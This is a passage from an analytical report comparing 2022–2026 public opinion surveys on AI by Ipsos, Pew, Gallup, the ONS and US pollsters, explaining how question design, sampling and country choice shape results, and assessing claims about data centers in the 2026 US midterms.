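Ipsos offered two explanations for the pause in 2024 that followed the jump. Attitudes might have peaked as people grew used to AI, or they might have reached a plateau, with worry likely to rise again as AI spread into schools, offices and entertainment. Over the next two editions, nervousness rose three points and then fell three, which supports neither explanation. Other answers have also changed slowly. The share of people who say AI has profoundly changed their daily lives was 49% in 2022 and 54%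 in 2026, a small increase given that chatbots went from a novelty to a product with more than a billion users in those years.

Small changes in the averages mean little because the list of countries keeps changing. At least one of the apparent one-point yearly declines in excitement, from 2024 to 2025, came from a change in the countries included. The published 2025 results omitted New Zealand and China, where 80% were excited in 2024. In the 30 countries in both editions, the average was 52% in both years.

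The same problem affects a more optimistic claim about the series. Stanford HAI's yearly review, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), states that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and concludes that optimism about AI is growing. Ipsos's own report gives 56% for 2025. Stanford HAI had unpublished figures for China, but these cannot explain the difference, because even if every Chinese respondent had seen more benefits than drawbacks, adding China to the other 30 countries would have raised the average only to about 57%. In the 30 countries that took part in both years, the average rose from 54.4% to 56%, less than half the increase Stanford HAI reports.

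National figures can also move sharply for reasons that are hard to identify. Stanford HAI reports that nervousness grew most in India between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points. That rise is too large to be sampling error, but Indian nervousness had fallen by seven points the year before, and such swings are weak evidence of a change in mood. The first edition also used an online sample in India, so its figure of 53% is not strictly comparable with the 65% from 2025, when most of the interviews were face to face.

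### Britain

Britain has one of the clearest national series because it took part in every edition and Ipsos considers its British sample representative of people under 75.

| Great Britain | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| Excited | not asked | 42% | 38% | 37% | 29% |
| More benefits than drawbacks | 38% | 46% | 46% | 43% | 38% |

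Between 2022 and 2023, Britons became much more nervous about AI and also more inclined to see benefits in it. Both changes are large enough to be real, and they don't contradict each other because the two statements don't measure opposite ends of one scale. Most likely, AI became familiar enough for people to form opinions about its good and bad sides.

Since then nervousness in Britain has hardly changed, but excitement fell eight points between 2025 and 2026. That is more than the five points or so that chance could produce, assuming Ipsos again interviewed about 1,000 people. At 29%, excitement in Britain is now lower than it was in any of the 30 countries surveyed in 2025.

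The trend in perceived benefits depends on which years are compared. Ipsos compares 2026 with 2023 and reports a drop from 46% to 38%. Stanford HAI compares 2025 with 2022 and lists Britain among the countries where optimism grew, by five points. Both calculations are correct. Over the whole series, the share rose after the arrival of ChatGPT and has now returned to its starting level of 38%.

Ipsos suggests that enthusiasm may have fallen because AI is not living up to the hype. It notes that only 35% of Britons say AI has profoundly changed their daily lives, compared with an average of 54% across the 32 countries. The British figure was already 33% in 2022, so it has barely risen despite several years of rapid progress in AI. Disappointment is therefore a reasonable guess, but so is economic pessimism. Only 18% expect AI to improve the national economy over the next three to five years,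 while 56% expect it to worsen the job market and 14% expect it to improve it.

Britons are less worried about their own work. 22% think AI is likely to replace them in their job within five years, compared with an average of 35% across the 32 countries. 45% of workers say that AI tools have saved them time in the past year. Public First found a similar gap in the United States, where people expect AI to be better for them than for society.

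Trust is also low in Britain, where 37% trust that companies using AI will protect their personal data, ten points below the average, and 38% trust AI not to discriminate, 17 points below. Still, half of Britons use AI tools they don't fully trust. Unease doesn't seem to stop many people from using AI products, and Public First's survey likewise found people who distrust American models but use them anyway.

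### Nervousness and rank

Ipsos's results broadly agree with Public First's. In both surveys, the United States, Canada and Britain are among the more pessimistic countries, and India, Singapore and Brazil are among the more optimistic. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because Public First probably also used online panels and so would have missed the same people in the less connected countries. Ipsos's 2025 edition did not include Nigeria or Vietnam, which had the most positive net scores in Public First's survey.

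The AI Monitor cannot be used to check Public First's headline. Its statements about AI do not compare it with other issues, so the answers cannot show whether people rank AI above or below immigration, energy security or other concerns. Half of the respondents say that AI products make them nervous, but this share is not directly comparable to Public First's third, because many of them may worry more about other things. Other respondents may be relaxed about the products and still put AI development near the top because of what it could do to jobs or to human control over machines. Comparing AI with other worries requires asking about them together, as Ipsos does in a separate monthly survey.

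If AI has climbed the public's list of concerns since 2023, growing nervousness about AI products is probably not the reason, because average nervousness across the countries surveyed is two points lower than it was then. The climb would have to come from something the AI Monitor doesn't measure, such as fear of future systems, more attention to AI in the news, or less concern about other issues.

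## The Pew and Gallup surveys of September 2026

On 17 September 2026, Pew Research Center published *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, a survey of 37 countries (Lippert, 2026). Less than a week later, the US polling company Gallup published its own survey of 37 countries, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). The headlines that followed gave opposite impressions of how people around the world feel about AI.

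Neither survey ranks AI against other public issues, so neither can confirm Public First's result. But they are a better guide to how people feel about AI than the Public First and Ipsos surveys, because Pew and Gallup select people at random and interview many of them by phone or face to face.

### Pew's sample and questions

Pew Research Center ran its first global survey about AI in 2025, in 25 countries. Outside the United States, it interviewed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April, or about 1,180 per country. It interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan and South Korea, and face to face in ten, including India, Kenya and Brazil. In Australia, it used an online panel that it had recruited at random. The American answers on concern and excitement came from 5,023 members of the American Trends Panel in June.

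The 2026 survey covers at least 12 more countries, including Thailand and the Philippines, and presumably uses the same mix of methods. Its American interviews ran from 22 to 28 June 2026.

In the US questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026), one question asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or "equally concerned and excited". Another asks whether, over the next 20 years, AI will lead to more jobs in the country, fewer jobs or not much difference. People can also say they are not sure. Pew reverses the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" for some respondents.

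### Jobs and inequality

Across the countries surveyed, a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs and 9% expected more. Another 13% expected little difference and 25% were not sure, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). The figures add up to less than 100% because each is a separate median, and the middle country may differ for each answer.

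Australians and South Koreans were the most pessimistic about jobs, with 76% in each country expecting fewer, followed by Americans at 71%. Nigerians were about as likely to expect more jobs (27%) as fewer (26%). That gap is within the margin of error, which is more than four points for a sample of about 1,000.

TechSpot reports that more people expected job losses than gains in 34 countries. The other three are apparently Nigeria, Thailand and the Philippines. In Thailand and the Philippines, the most common answer was "not sure", so more people there may still have expected losses than gains. TechSpot's 34 are therefore probably the countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common of the four answers.

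A low share expecting job losses can reflect uncertainty as well as confidence. In many of the middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer and less-educated people were more often unsure. But uncertainty does not fully explain the low share in Nigeria, where people who expected the number of jobs to change were as likely to expect growth as loss.

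Pew also asked about economic inequality. More people expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, especially in wealthier countries. Some technology executives have predicted that AI will narrow the gap.

### Concern, excitement and the change since 2025

On the question about feelings, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited in 2026, while 41% were equally concerned and excited. In 2025, the medians were 34% and 42%. The three-point rise in concern may come partly from the longer list of countries. In its summary, Pew reports growing concern only "in some places".

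In the United States, where Pew has asked the question for longest, the balance has hardly moved in three years.

| United States | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Jul–Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jun 2025 | Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

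The question was worded somewhat differently in 2021, but the wording has not changed since the large shift in concern that followed. Concern rose 14 points between December 2022, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old, and the following summer. Ipsos found a similar jump in nervousness across many countries around the same time.

The table does not show the sharp turn against AI that Public First found among Americans between 2025 and 2026. Public First's net score on AI's effect on society fell by 13 points in that year, while the gap between excitement and concern in Pew's survey widened by only three points, which could be sampling error. Both results may be right, because the questions differ. An American who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 could have become much gloomier about AI without changing that answer.

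Americans have become more pessimistic on Pew's jobs question. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026, while the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%. The United States is the only country with an earlier result for comparison.

The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among Americans aged 18 to 29, from 61% to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It rose by eight points among people aged 30 to 49, three among those aged 50 to 64, and five among those 65 and older. Even if Pew had interviewed only 500 people under 30 each time, the margin of error on the change would be about six points, so a rise of 12 is unlikely to be due to chance.

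Americans under 30 have also become more concerned about AI. In 2021, 31% were mainly concerned and 25% mainly excited, but by 2026, 55% were mainly concerned and 11% mainly excited, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. The share who were mainly concerned went from six points below the national figure to three points above it. This supports Public First's finding, based on very few respondents, that young Americans have turned against AI.

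They may be unusual internationally. In 2025, older people were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. By 2026, however, adults under 35 in several countries were the age group most likely to expect job losses.

### Gallup's sample and questions

Gallup's survey is part of its annual World Poll, which will ask about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of the first 37 countries between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). The World Poll has traditionally interviewed people by phone in richer countries and face to face elsewhere.

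Microsoft, Gallup's partner in the survey, sells AI products and may prefer good news about them, but Gallup has explained in some detail how it developed the questions. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025.

The trial version included a question on whether AI made people feel "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. Many participants refused to choose. One woman in India called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a man in South Africa expressed pride, unease and fear in the same interview. A British participant was not very worried for themselves but was worried about jobs for people early in their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes/no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so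 on.

The interviews also changed how Gallup explains AI. A general definition of AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused people more than it helped them. The final questionnaire describes common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools that are well known in each country. This makes the questions easier to understand, but like Ipsos's phrase "products and services", it directs attention to things people can use today.

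Gallup first asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the later questions for those who haven't. A median of 81% had. In a country where 81% of adults have heard of AI, if 55% of that group expect it to improve their lives, they make up only about 45% of all adults. Leaving out people who haven't heard of AI probably also makes the results more optimistic, since Pew found in 2025 that people who are online almost constantly are more aware of AI and more likely to be excited about it.

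### Feelings, use and trust in Gallup's results

In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. China had the highest share of positive answers, at 93%, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Estudio* (2026).

In 25 countries, most adults who were aware of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, but most thought it would be good for their country in only 18. People seem more hopeful about themselves than about society, as in Public First's American results and Ipsos's British ones.

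Many people who feel positive about AI have never used it. ABC Color's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026) reports that a median of 57% of people had never used AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that a median of 43% use it daily. These figures conflict, because if 57% have never used AI, 43% is the share who have ever used it, and daily users must be fewer.

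Gallup's trust question covers only whether people trust AI to provide accurate information, not whether they think it is safe, treats people fairly or protects their private details. Daily users tended to trust AI's accuracy, but some people with positive feelings about AI did not. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry less. The survey can't show whether using AI reassures people or whether people who already trust it use it more.

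Worry was still high in several Western countries with many AI users, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". Begeek reports that 68% of daily users in the United States said they were worried. An invented example of two countries shows how the two patterns are compatible.

| | Share who use AI | Users who worry | Non-users who worry | Everyone who worries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
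| Country A | 60% | 60% | 80% | 68% |
| Country B | 20% | 30% | 40% | 38% |

Users worry less than non-users in both countries, yet Country A, which has more users, has more worry overall. Something other than use, such as news coverage or distrust of companies, would have to make everyone there more worried. Accounts of Gallup's results differ on how closely a country's optimism follows its AI use. Gault writes that positive feelings generally rose with adoption, while RedUSERS's *La IA despierta más optimismo que pesimismo* (2026) says that optimism is not tied to greater adoption.

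Negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Diego-Rosell suggests that where people already feel a lot of worry or stress, some of it may carry over into their answers about AI. That is plausible for Palestine, where people were living through a violent conflict, but less convincing for the United States, because Pew's and Ipsos's surveys also find unusually high concern there.

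The Netherlands, Canada, the UK, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all ranked near the top for worry. English is an official or main language in all of them except the Netherlands, which fits Ipsos's finding that nervousness is highest in English-speaking countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". It seems too early to conclude that, because he had not yet seen results from Germany or France, and the first 37 countries did not include India. In Ipsos's 2025 survey, Indians were more nervous than people in any other country except Australia.

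### How mixed feelings produce opposite results

The most important difference between the questionnaires, as between Pew's and Ipsos's, is how they count people with mixed feelings.

| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Increased use of AI in daily life | AI, described through common uses and familiar tools |
| Format | One question comparing two feelings | A separate yes/no question for each feeling |
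| Middle answer | "Equally concerned and excited" | None, but people can say yes to several feelings |
| Someone with evenly mixed feelings | Counts as neither mainly excited nor mainly concerned | Can count as both positive and negative |
| Someone with both feelings who leans towards worry | Counts only as concerned | Can count as both positive and negative |

The same people can therefore seem pessimistic in one survey and optimistic in the other. The next table divides 100 hypothetical people into groups so that their answers to Pew's question match the 2025 medians.

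| What they feel | People | Answer to Pew's question | Any positive feeling? | Any negative feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only positive | 10 | More excited | Yes | No |
| Both, mostly positive | 6 | More excited | Yes | Yes |
| Both equally | 42 | Equally both | Yes | Yes |
| Both, mostly negative | 29 | More concerned | Yes | Yes |
| Only negative | 5 | More concerned | No | Yes |
| Neither | 8 | No answer | No | No |

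In this example, a pollster using Pew's question would find more than twice as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited. A pollster who asked about positive and negative feelings separately would find 87 people with a positive feeling and 82 with a negative one, and could report that positive feelings lead. The 77 people who feel both count equally on each side, so the lead depends only on the 10 people with purely positive feelings and the 5 with purely negative ones. The 29 people who feel both but lean towards concern decide the result of Pew's question.

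Pew's middle answer also keeps the other two shares low, but it probably does not create the lead for concern on its own. Without it, the 42% who chose "equally" would have to take a side, as people did in Gallup's trial question. About 71% of them would have to choose excitement for the excited to match the concerned. If fewer did, concern would still lead, and with a much larger share of the public.

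In the United States, 52% of respondents in 2026 were mainly concerned about AI, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Even if everyone in the second group had chosen excitement, the excited share would have been only 46%. This fits Gallup's finding that the United States was one of the few countries where negative feelings were more common than positive ones.

Another large survey that measures positive and negative feelings separately also finds that both are common. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, which covers 47 countries, reports that 68% are optimistic about AI and 61% are worried, so at least 29% must be both. Optimism is more common than worry, much as positive feelings are more common than negative ones in most of Gallup's countries.

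However, asking about positive and negative feelings separately does not always find more positive feeling. Ipsos also asks separate questions, and in 2026 it found more than twice as many Britons nervous about AI products as excited. Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in the UK that year, even though British worry was among the highest in its survey. Both pollsters let people report mixed feelings, so the question format cannot explain this difference.

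The choice of emotions may explain the difference. "Excited" is a strong word, and a Briton who would not use it might still say that AI makes them happy. How Gallup combines the answers could also matter. Suppose 50% of people say AI makes them happy, 60% say worried and 10% say sad. If a pollster counts everyone with at least one negative feeling, the negative share is at least 60%, which is higher than the positive share. If the pollster averages the two negative answers, the negative share is only 35%. Few people are likely to feel sad about a chatbot, so including sadness in an average would make a country look more positive than asking about worry alone would.

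### The choice of countries

The two surveys cover different sets of 37 countries. Pew's 2025 survey included India and Australia, which are not among Gallup's first 37, and Germany and France, which were not in the Gallup results that Diego-Rosell had seen. Gallup's set includes China, where Pew did not ask about AI in 2025, as well as Egypt, Palestine, Malta and Singapore.

These differences explain little of the contrast. If Gallup had added Germany, France, India, Australia and Malaysia, and negative feelings had led in all five, positive feelings would still have led in 34 of 42 countries, or about 81%. If Gallup had instead left out China, positive feelings would have led in 33 of 36. Both surveys also report results by country or as medians, so a very large country cannot dominate them.

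Comparing results within a country avoids the problem. Both organisations have polled at least four of the same countries: Canada, the Netherlands, the UK and the United States. Their results for Americans are similar, with more concern than excitement about AI in Pew's survey and more negative than positive views in Gallup's.

Pew and Gallup got different results in Canada. In 2025, only 9% of Canadians told Pew that they were mainly excited about AI, the lowest share in any of the 25 countries, according to Gondola, a website that carried a report on the survey. More were mainly concerned, since the lowest share for concern in any country was 16%. In 2026, Gallup found more positive than negative feeling in Canada, along with a high level of worry. The difference probably comes from the questions rather than the year between the surveys, because the American and British trends don't suggest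 that English-speaking countries became more positive about AI in that time.

Like Canada, the UK and the Netherlands were among the most worried countries in Gallup's survey but had more positive than negative feeling overall. Whether a pollster would describe the three countries as anxious or optimistic therefore depends on which of the two measures is reported.

### South Korea

The contrast comes partly from what the pollsters chose to emphasise. Pew's title is about what people expect to happen to jobs, while Gallup's is about optimism. People can be positive on one and negative on the other, as in South Korea.

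In both South Korea and Australia, 76% of people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But in Pew's 2025 survey, about half of Australians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. More South Koreans, 22%, were more excited than concerned. With a sample of about 1,180, the margin of error on the six-point gap between the two South Korean groups is about 3.5 points, so the gap probably wasn't due to chance.

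Excitement about AI may no longer exceed concern in South Korea. TechSpot reports that Israel was the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned in 2026. But even if the share of South Koreans who were mainly concerned had doubled from 16% to 32%, at least 44% would still expect fewer jobs without being mainly concerned about AI.

Some people almost certainly expect job losses and are also mainly excited, although these figures do not prove it. The 76% who expect fewer jobs and the 22% who are mainly excited add up to 98%, so in theory the two groups might not overlap. But that would require nearly everyone who did not expect fewer jobs, including those who were unsure, to be mainly excited.

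Many South Koreans seem to think AI threatens their own jobs as well as other people's. In a 2026 survey by the financial information company S&P Global (2026), 67% of internet users in South Korea agreed at least somewhat that AI could replace their own job. Yet in Ipsos's 2025 survey, far more South Koreans were excited about AI products than nervous about them.

People can hold both views for several reasons. They may expect AI to take over dull work, improve medicine or strengthen the country's industry, and think these benefits outweigh the loss of some jobs. Twenty years is also long enough for many people to retire or change careers. In Gallup's trial interviews, a South African said of AI, "It can very easily replace me in my industries", but thought it could also make the world better for everybody.

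Education shows a similar pattern within countries. In 2026, better-educated people in many middle-income countries were more likely to expect job losses, although Pew had found in 2025 that less-educated people were generally more concerned about AI. Whether people expect job losses is therefore a poor measure of how they feel about AI.

### The headlines

Both pollsters' titles are accurate, but each covers only part of the results. Pew could have led with the median of 41% who were equally concerned and excited, slightly more than the 37% who were mainly concerned. Gallup could have led with worry in the West, which it mentions in its summary.

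News outlets made the contrast sharper. Euronews' *Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds* (2026) described people's expectations as emotions. Pew asked people what they thought would happen to jobs, and someone can expect fewer jobs without being afraid. Euronews also wrote that "Fear of AI job losses now outweighs hope of new jobs", which suggests a recent change. Pew could compare the answers with an earlier year only in the United States, where expected losses already far exceeded expected gains in 2024.

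TechSpot said in its headline that "most of the world" expects AI to shrink the job market. This is true if it means most of the countries surveyed, but the median share of the public expecting fewer jobs across those countries was 46%, less than half.

The reports on Gallup's survey had similar problems. Chalfant's headline, that adults worldwide "feel more positive on AI", could easily suggest that opinion had improved. The article makes clear that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones, and Gallup's questions were new, so there were no earlier results to compare. Gault wrote that most people surveyed expected AI to improve their country, but a majority of AI-aware adults held that view in only 18 of the 37 countries.

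Outlets also drew very different headlines from the same Gallup results, which could support a gloomy headline even without Pew's. GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026) presented Americans as the exception in a hopeful world, while Begeek led with the worries of Americans who use AI daily.

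## Surveys that ask for a country's biggest problems today

Public First asked people about the next five years. Other pollsters ask what a country's biggest problems are now, and AI is either a very rare answer or absent from their results.

### Gallup's question in 107 countries

In 2025 Gallup added an open-ended question to its World Poll: "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing currently?" Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) gives the results for 107 countries. Gallup interviewed random samples of about 1,000 or more people in each country, by phone or face to face, between March and October 2025. It sorted most of the answers into 12 categories.

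| Category | Median share across 107 countries |
|---|---|
| Economy | 23% |
| Work and employment | 10% |
| Politics and government | 8% |
| Safety and security | 7% |
| Food and shelter | 3% |
| Social issues | 3% |
| Environment and climate change | 3% |
| Health | 3% |
| Education | 2% |
| Immigration | 1% |
| Infrastructure | 1% |
| Media | less than 1% |

None of Gallup's 12 categories covers AI or technology, and Gallup doesn't explain how it coded answers about AI. Someone who said that AI was destroying jobs may have been counted under work, and someone who complained about fake videos under media. An answer of just "artificial intelligence" presumably fell outside the 12 categories. In the United States and Canada, a median of 16% named a problem outside them, but that figure includes every other unusual answer too. AI was probably a rare answer worldwide, since Gallup gave the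 media its own category even though a median of less than 1% named it.

A question that allows one answer records only the problem each person considers most pressing. In Ukraine, 83% named safety and security, and no other problem reached 10%, though Ukrainians no doubt worry about prices, corruption and hospitals too.

The problems people see today can differ greatly from the ones they expect, as the results for work show. A median of only 4% in high-income countries named work as the main problem, compared with 20% in lower-middle-income countries. Yet people in some rich countries, such as Australia, South Korea and the United States, were among the most likely to tell Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs.

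Gallup also found that concern about immigration is concentrated in rich countries that attract migrants, including the UK, where 21% named it, and the Netherlands, where 13% did. Hardly anyone named it in most of the world. This affects Public First's comparison with immigration because seven of its 15 countries are emerging economies, so an issue could outrank immigration in the pooled results without being a leading concern in any country.

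### Ipsos's monthly list of worries

Ipsos runs a monthly survey in which people choose, from a fixed list, the three topics they find most worrying in their country. For the June 2026 edition of *What Worries the World?* (2026), Ipsos interviewed 22,032 adults online in 30 countries between 22 May and 5 June. Crime and violence (32%) and inflation (32%) were the most common choices, averaged across countries, followed by unemployment (29%), poverty and social inequality (29%), and financial or political corruption (28%).

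AI does not appear in these results. Ipsos's report does not include the full list of topics, so AI may not have been an option. If it was, it averaged no more than 28% and was not the top worry in any of the 30 countries.

The survey covers 13 of Public First's 15 countries, all except Nigeria and Vietnam. The top worry varies a lot among those 13.

| June 2026 | Top worry | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|
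| Indonesia | Corruption | 65% |
| South Africa | Unemployment | 65% |
| Singapore | Inflation | 63% |
| Mexico | Crime and violence | 59% |
| Canada | Inflation | 51% |
| Poland | Healthcare | 50% |
| Brazil | Crime and violence | 47% |
| India | Unemployment | 46% |
| United States | Inflation | 45% |
| France | Crime and violence, inflation | 38% each |
| Germany | Poverty and social inequality | 37% |
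| Great Britain | Healthcare, immigration control | 34% each |
| Japan | Inflation | 34% |

Because each country has its own main worry, no single issue gets a high average, and an issue can lead the international ranking with a fairly modest share. Suppose Ipsos added AI to the list, 34% of people in every country chose it, and it drew those choices evenly from the other topics. Crime and inflation would each fall from 32% to about 28%, and AI would have the highest average across countries by more than five points. But it would come first in only about eight of the 30 countries, including Japan, Britain, Germany and France. In the United States, inflation would still be well ahead of AI.

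Present-day worries also change quickly with the news, which can draw attention away from slower-moving concerns. Average concern about inflation rose four points in April, in the early weeks of the Iran war. In Britain, the share worried about the rise of extremism increased from 17% to 23% in a month, after anti-immigration protests and a far-right rally in London.

### The British list

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, also shows people a list but lets them choose several issues. ONS (2026) reports the answers of 3,510 adults in Great Britain from 3 to 28 June. The cost of living came first with 88%, ahead of the National Health Service (78%), the economy (70%), crime (61%), immigration (59%), employment (54%), the environment and climate change (53%) and housing (52%). These eight shares add up to 515%, so people chose at least five issues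 on average.

AI is not among the issues in the ONS bulletin. A third of people choosing AI was enough for a headline in Public First's survey, but the same share in the ONS survey would have put it below all eight of these issues.

Ipsos polled Britain at almost the same time, and the two sets of results look as if they came from different countries.

| Great Britain, June 2026 | ONS (several choices) | Ipsos (three choices) |
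|---|---|---|
| Cost of living or inflation | 88% | 33% |
| The NHS or healthcare | 78% | 34% |
| Immigration | 59% | 34% |

The number of concerns respondents could choose is probably the main reason for the gap, though the wording and samples also differ. It probably changed the order too, since immigration tied for first in Ipsos's survey but ranked below at least four other issues in the ONS survey. Without knowing how many concerns Public First's respondents could choose, it is impossible to say whether a third of them choosing an issue makes it a leading concern, as in Ipsos's survey, or a minor one, as in the ONS survey.

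The same ONS survey shows that Britons have become more wary of AI. In June, 38% thought it brought more risks than benefits, up from 25% in August 2024, while 13% thought it brought more benefits than risks. ONS draws its sample at random from people who took part in its earlier surveys, so this rise is stronger evidence than a similar rise in an opt-in panel would be.

Some concern about AI may also be counted under other issues, such as employment. The share of adults who call employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026. ONS does not link the increase to AI, and a weaker job market could explain it. But almost half of adults under 50 think AI could put their job at risk, and someone with that fear could reasonably choose "employment".

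### How many Americans name AI

The United States has the best evidence on unprompted mentions, because Gallup has asked Americans about the country's most important problem for about 90 years and now asks monthly. In July 2026 it interviewed a random sample of 1,200 adults by phone. The answer categories in Gallup (2026) include "Advancement of computers/technology", where an answer about AI would most naturally fit. After weighting, about three of the 1,200 people gave an answer in that category.

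The share of Americans who named AI never rose above 1% between January and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running table of the results. As in the global survey, some answers about AI may have been counted in other categories. In September, 1% of Americans named technology, 1% named unemployment or jobs, and 5% named non-economic problems that had no code of their own. Even if all these answers had been about AI, the total would have been about 7%. By comparison, 30% named the government and poor leadership, 13% named inflation, and 10% named immigration.

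AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry in Public First's survey, but only immigration gets more than about 1% in Gallup's. Between January and September, no more than 1% of Americans named energy shortages and no more than 1% named the situation with China, although 2% to 4% named fuel prices in most months and up to 8% named war in the Middle East. Energy security and geopolitical rivalry are therefore easy issues to outrank, at least as pollsters word them.

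In July, Pew Research Center asked a different open-ended question about the one issue people would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) is based on a survey of 3,554 adults from Pew's probability panel. Among registered voters, 29% gave an economic answer, 9% mentioned government ethics and reform, and 7% mentioned immigration. Pew lists every answer that reached 4%, and AI is not among them.

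Two other American pollsters included AI in a list of issues. In June, Echelon Insights asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country today, and then the second biggest, from 16 options in random order. In May, Navigator Research asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested congressional districts which issue Congress should make a top priority.

| United States, 2026 | List shown? | Share naming AI |
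|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | Yes | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Yes | 1% first, 4% first or second |
| Gallup, July | No | less than 0.5% (all technology) |
| Pew Research Center, July | No | less than 4% |
| Gallup, September | No | 1% (all technology) |

These results, including those for the two lists in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), are relevant to the suspicion that Public First created its finding by offering "AI development" as an answer. Listing an issue can raise the share of people who choose it, as it did for the economy in Pew's example from the 2008 election, and that share has more room to rise when few people would think of the issue by themselves.

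But in Echelon's survey, only 4% of voters chose AI when asked to pick two issues from a list of 16. If they had picked at random, each issue would have got 12.5%. The cost of living got 46%. Including AI on a list is therefore not enough to make a third of the public choose it as a concern, at least when American voters are picking today's two biggest issues.

Something else in Public First's survey must have helped AI rank so high. The survey may have allowed more choices, and its question was about the next five years. Its list of options could also matter. The cost of living and "jobs and the economy" together took 39% of the first choices in Echelon's survey, so if a list left out either one, many people would have picked something else. AI's share may also have been higher in other countries than in the United States. The published accounts don't give enough detail to separate these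 explanations.

### The US midterms

An issue that few people call the country's biggest problem can still influence votes, so the congressional elections of November 2026 offer another test of how much AI matters to the public. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. It found that 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, while 6% chose AI or data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on.

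By autumn, data centers had become one of the most discussed topics of the campaign. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls, and that large majorities opposed building one in their community. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) goes further, calling them "a top issue" for a majority.

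That description is misleading. CBS News itself adds that data centers were not the most crucial issue, and surveys that made voters choose found other priorities. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), a Gallup report from late October.

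The results are compatible because voters can call any number of issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Someone who cares most about prices may also dislike a data center planned nearby. A high share on the "major factor" question shows that an issue matters to many people, but not how it compares with others.

It is harder to establish whether data centers changed the outcome of the 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, while political groups that favoured faster AI development got little for their spending. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) makes the causal claim in its title.

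CBS News found that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats. This would be true even if the issue had not changed anyone's vote, as long as Democrats disliked data centers more than Republicans did. For example, if 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans all vote for their usual party, and 90 of the Democrats and 60 of the Republicans oppose data centers, then 60% of the opponents vote Democratic. In the exit polls, most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

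Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked at the candidates instead. Newsweek had rated members of Congress on their AI policies, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were "AI boosters". That count would be meaningful only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who won. Republicans were much friendlier to data centers than Democrats in Newsweek's ratings, averaging 3.64 out of 5 compared with 1.97, so any large Republican loss would have removed mostly supporters of data centers. The Senate evidence is even weaker. Two of the five defeated Republicans had booster scores, which is 40%, but Newsweek gives 60%, apparently because it counted a third Republican who had received large donations from the AI industry.

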